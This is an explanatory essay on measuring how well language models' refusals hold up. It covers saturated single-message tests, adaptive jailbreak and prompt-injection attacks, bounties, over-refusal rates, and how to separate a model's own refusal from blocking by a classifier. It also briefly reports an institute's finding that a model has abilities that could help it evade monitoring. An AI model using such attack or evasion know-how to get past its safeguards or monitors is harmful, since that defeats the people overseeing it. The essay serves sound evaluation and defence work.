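A prompt set can also become so easy that it no longer separates good models. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (a system card is the report on capabilities and safety tests that a developer publishes with a model) gives results for single harmful messages, which can serve as a bare baseline. Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly 97.27% of the time (±0.43 points), and Opus 4.1 did so 98.76% of the time (±0.29 points). If those margins are 95% intervals, they correspond to about 5,500 independent responses per model, so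 the improvement is unlikely to be chance.

The figure for the later Opus 4.5 was 99.78%, and the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* calls the test saturated. In 5,500 responses, a failure rate of 0.22% would mean about 12 failures, too few to rank two good models reliably. The commentary argues that the refusal rate on benign requests is now the real test. That rate rose from 0.13% for Opus 4.1 to 0.23% for Opus 4.5, which is still low. Neither figure measures how well refusal holds inside a wrapper, so saturation on plain requests is also a reason to test harder prompts.

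### The case for adaptive attacks

Researchers who study image classifiers learned to distrust fixed attacks through repeated mistakes. They would test a new defence with existing attacks and publish a good result, and others would soon show that the evaluation was incorrect or incomplete. Carlini and colleagues point out that existing attacks are tuned to existing defences, so these attacks may work poorly on a new defence for reasons unrelated to its strength.

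*Gradient masking* is their typical example. Many attacks on image classifiers use gradients, which show how changing each pixel would affect the output. Some defences made the gradients useless without removing the altered images that fool the classifier. The standard attacks then failed and the classifier seemed robust, but an attacker who understood the defence could still find those images. A refusal gate could similarly pass a wrapper test by rejecting prompts with the surface features of known templates, while other forms of the same request still work.

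Carlini and colleagues want testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, which security engineers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The principle allows a defender to keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if the secret is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. A developer can therefore keep test prompts private to keep them out of the training data, but can't use attackers' ignorance of how a model learned to refuse as evidence that the model is safe.

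*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) applies this advice to thirteen defences for image classifiers. For each one, the researchers read the original paper for signs of a remaining weakness, ran experiments to test their ideas and designed an attack for that defence. They accept that some of the techniques may improve robustness, but argue that only a strong adaptive evaluation can support a claim that they do.

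The same pattern has appeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 recent defences, most with published failure rates near zero, were broken by attacks adapted to them. Only two of the 12 were tested against jailbreaks, and only one of those two retrains the model. The other ten were tested against prompt injection, and several of them were filters separate from the model. The result is strong evidence against relying on static tests, but it doesn't measure how well refusal training works in general.

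### Skill, repeatability and effort

The main objection to adaptive testing is that its results depend on the attacker. An expert and a beginner who each spend a day on the same model may report very different success rates. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that human testers vary in skill and that testing with many people is expensive. Their online competition had over 500 participants, which few laboratories could match. Because they followed each defence's original evaluation procedure where they could, they also warn against using their figures to compare defences.

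Repeating an adaptive test can be slow even for skilled researchers. Carlini and colleagues mention a 2018 analysis of image defences in which the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as evaluating them. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask developers to release working code and the exact model they tested.

Researchers partly addressed this problem for image classifiers by standardising the search. *AutoAttack*, introduced in 2020, combines four attacks with fixed settings and automatic checks that each search has finished. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular response to the 2019 advice and uses it on 1,024 images per model. AutoAttack searches again for every image and every model, so a developer can't memorise its inputs, but other laboratories can still repeat the procedure. It is less tailored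 than an attack built for one defence, but much harder to overfit than a fixed list.

Language models have no standard attack as dependable as those for image models. Nasr and colleagues consider their own automated attacks less reliable than the usual image attacks and recommend human testing as well. The nearest equivalent to a standard attack is a model that writes new prompts for each target, with its version, settings and number of calls fixed. It will become less useful as a test if developers also use it to generate training data.

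The repeatability objection applies mainly to failed attacks. When an adaptive attacker succeeds, the tester can confirm the weakness without repeating the search by saving the final prompt, sending it again several times and having other people judge the responses. When the search finds nothing, the only evidence is the record of the effort, so the result is about as informative as that record.

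The rule of three can give a rough upper limit on how often expert testers succeed. If testers of equal skill find successful attacks at a constant rate, and they find none in $H$ hours, the upper limit on that rate is about $3/H$ per hour. After 1,000 hours without a success, the limit is about one success per 333 hours. But if beginners with no chance of succeeding spent 900 of those hours, only the experts' 100 hours count, and the limit for experts is about one success per 33 hours. Total hours are therefore hard to interpret without some measure of the testers' skill.

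Researchers also disagree about how much effort to allow an attacker. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much computing power it takes to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can overcome in a day doesn't offer the security that cryptography does. Ehghaghi and colleagues, by contrast, give a model credit if attacking it takes more effort. Both views have merit, and a tester can serve both by running the strongest attack available and reporting its success at every level of effort.

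### What developers publish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports a fixed test and an adaptive one. In both, OpenAI attacked the main model without its production safeguards, so the results reflect the model's own behaviour. The table compares these tests with Anthropic's test of single messages, and its OpenAI entries cover only the card's section on jailbreaks.

| | OpenAI, fixed prompts | OpenAI, adaptive attackers | Anthropic, single messages |
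|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Requests | Biological, violence and cybersecurity risks | Harmful requests, with no list of topics | Requests that violate policy |
| Wrappers | Prompts by attacker models, half of them by an attacker held out of training | Several turns, which the attackers adjust to the model's answers; all attackers held out of training | None |
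| Attempts | Counts each attack separately | Counts a success for the model only if it withstands all $n$ attempts | One message per conversation |
| What the judge looks for | Refusal to give unsafe help | Whether a response could meaningfully help with harm | Harmless response |
| Judge's error rates | Not given | Not given | Outside this comparison |
| Expert hours | Not given | Not given | Not relevant to a fixed list |
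| Missing for an estimate of lost refusal | The same requests without wrappers | The same requests without wrappers | The same requests in wrappers |

The last row shows the main gap for anyone who wants to measure loss of refusal. OpenAI reports a failure rate for wrapped requests and Anthropic reports one for bare requests. Subtracting one from the other would not isolate the wrapper's effect, because the two rates come from different models, requests and judges.

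OpenAI's held-out attacker is a good safeguard against overfitting, because Astra can't have trained on that attacker's prompts. But it doesn't make the comparison with older models fair. OpenAI says the attackers were instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so those models should have lower refusal rates.

Suppose, for example, that an old and a new model each fail on 200 of the same 1,000 adversarial prompts, with 80 failures in common. If the tester keeps only the 200 prompts that broke the old model, the old model refuses none of them and the new one refuses 120. The new model appears to be 60 percentage points better, though the two are equally robust on the full set.

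OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If attackers designed those prompts to break older models too, some of the 32.5-point difference comes from the choice of prompts. Astra's 8.5% failure rate doesn't have this problem, but it applies only to those prompts and could be much higher against an attacker targeting Astra directly.

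The adaptive test is better suited to comparing models because the attackers can respond to each model's answers. OpenAI reports the share of cases in which the model gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts, which equals $1-\mathrm{ASR@}n$. Astra improved on earlier models here too, against attackers quite different from those used in its training, which supports OpenAI's claim that the robustness generalises. However, each attempt is a conversation with several turns and may take many target calls, so the attack budget can be much larger than $n$ calls. The judge also scores harm, so an inept attempt to help could count as a success for the model even though its refusal gate had failed.

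Developers also change the tests in their system cards over time. OpenAI introduced a set of difficult conversations based on real use because models had nearly saturated its earlier ones. It advises against comparing scores from different cards because policies, datasets and graders change, so a reader looking for a trend needs old and new models in the same table. Even then, the scores for older models come from their latest versions, which may differ from the versions at launch.

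Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless responses to single harmful messages and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In longer conversations, Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8, but in some harm-reduction contexts its responses were longer and more detailed than Anthropic would like. Counting only refusals would miss this change if both models answered.

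Published attack rates can also be confusing because companies report them for different kinds of task. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* notes that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 reports attack success over campaigns of 200 attempts each. Its examples come from agents that write code or operate a computer. Attacks on such agents may work by planting instructions in the material an agent reads, so their success rates are not a substitute for refusal rates.

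### Outside testers and bounties

A laboratory that tests another's models can run the same attacks on its own. In 2025 OpenAI tested how robust the trained-in safeguards of Anthropic's Claude models were, and found that they did less well than its own o3 and o4-mini. In one scenario, though, the Claude models were level with o3 once OpenAI had allowed for errors by its automated grader, so the ranking there depended partly on the grader.

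Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models. The institute's account in the Astra card covers whether people could monitor the model's reasoning, not refusal, but it is a useful example of a limited claim. The institute found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but it had little time, did not test directly whether Astra does so, and makes no claim about how well monitoring works overall. A report that testers found no jailbreak should be equally specific about the attacks they had no time to try.

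A bounty programme pays outsiders for attacks that work. It can attract people the company would not have hired, and every valid claim comes with a prompt that others can check. If nobody claims the reward, what that shows depends on who took part, how long they spent, how much money was on offer and what they had to break. For example, Anthropic has run a bounty programme for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen prompts and responses separately from the model, so the outcome reflects the classifiers and model together, not learned refusal alone.

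### Refusal by the model and blocking by a classifier

Xu and colleagues divide defences into five types by where they act. Some screen the prompt before the model receives it, some add safety instructions to the system prompt, some retrain the model, some intervene while it writes, and some check the finished response. Only retraining changes the learned refusal gate. OpenAI combines the model's refusals with separate classifiers and later detection of abuse. Some of its classifiers read the model's activations, but they still count as external in a refusal test if the tester can switch them off without changing the gate.

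Results for the combined system can hide large changes in the gate. Let $a$ be the share of wrapped requests on which the model alone fails to refuse, and $b$ the share of those failures that a classifier blocks. The system's failure rate is

$$F=a(1-b)$$

If an old model fails on 40% of requests and its classifier blocks 95% of those failures, the system fails on 2%. If a new model fails on 10% and its classifier blocks only 80% of those failures, the system again fails on 2%. The model has improved and the classifier has got worse, but a user sees no difference. If the developer removed the classifier, the old model would expose users to four times as many failures as the new one.

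A tester has to measure $b$ on requests where the model failed. Multiplying the two layers' overall miss rates gives the right $F$ only if the misses are independent. Suppose the model fails on 10% of wrapped requests and the classifier misses 10%. Both layers fail together on 1% of requests if their misses are independent, on 10% if the same wrappers defeat both, and on none if they never fail on the same request.

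Testing only with the classifier switched on doesn't reveal the gate's refusal rate either. For example, an input classifier might block 150 of 200 wrapped requests before they reach the model, which then refuses 40 of the remaining 50. The model's refusal rate on all 200 could be anywhere from 20%, if it would have answered every blocked request, to 95%, if it would have refused them all. The observed 80% covers only the requests that the classifier let through, which are not a typical sample.

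Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking the complete defence and also testing it with components removed. For a chat system, this means sending the same bare, wrapped and harmless requests with the classifier on and off. Testing with the classifier off measures how much the wrappers reduce the model's refusals, while testing with it on shows what a user of the service could obtain. The harmless requests are needed because a classifier can block legitimate work that the model would have done. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more at launch than it ultimately intends.

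Outsiders usually can't switch a classifier off, and a response it blocks may look like a refusal by the model. They can record whether the service returned an error, cut off a response partway through or displayed a refusal in the model's own words, but these signs don't always show whether the classifier or the model acted.

The model's own refusal threshold may change during a test. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of potentially risky cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. An outsider who sends hundreds of harmful prompts from one account might trigger that setting and measure stricter refusals than most users get. If the tester sends the bare prompts first and the wrapped ones later, the change could make the wrappers seem to strengthen refusal. Random ordering, already useful against silent updates, also reduces this bias, and the tester can repeat some early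 prompts at the end to check whether the model's behaviour has changed.
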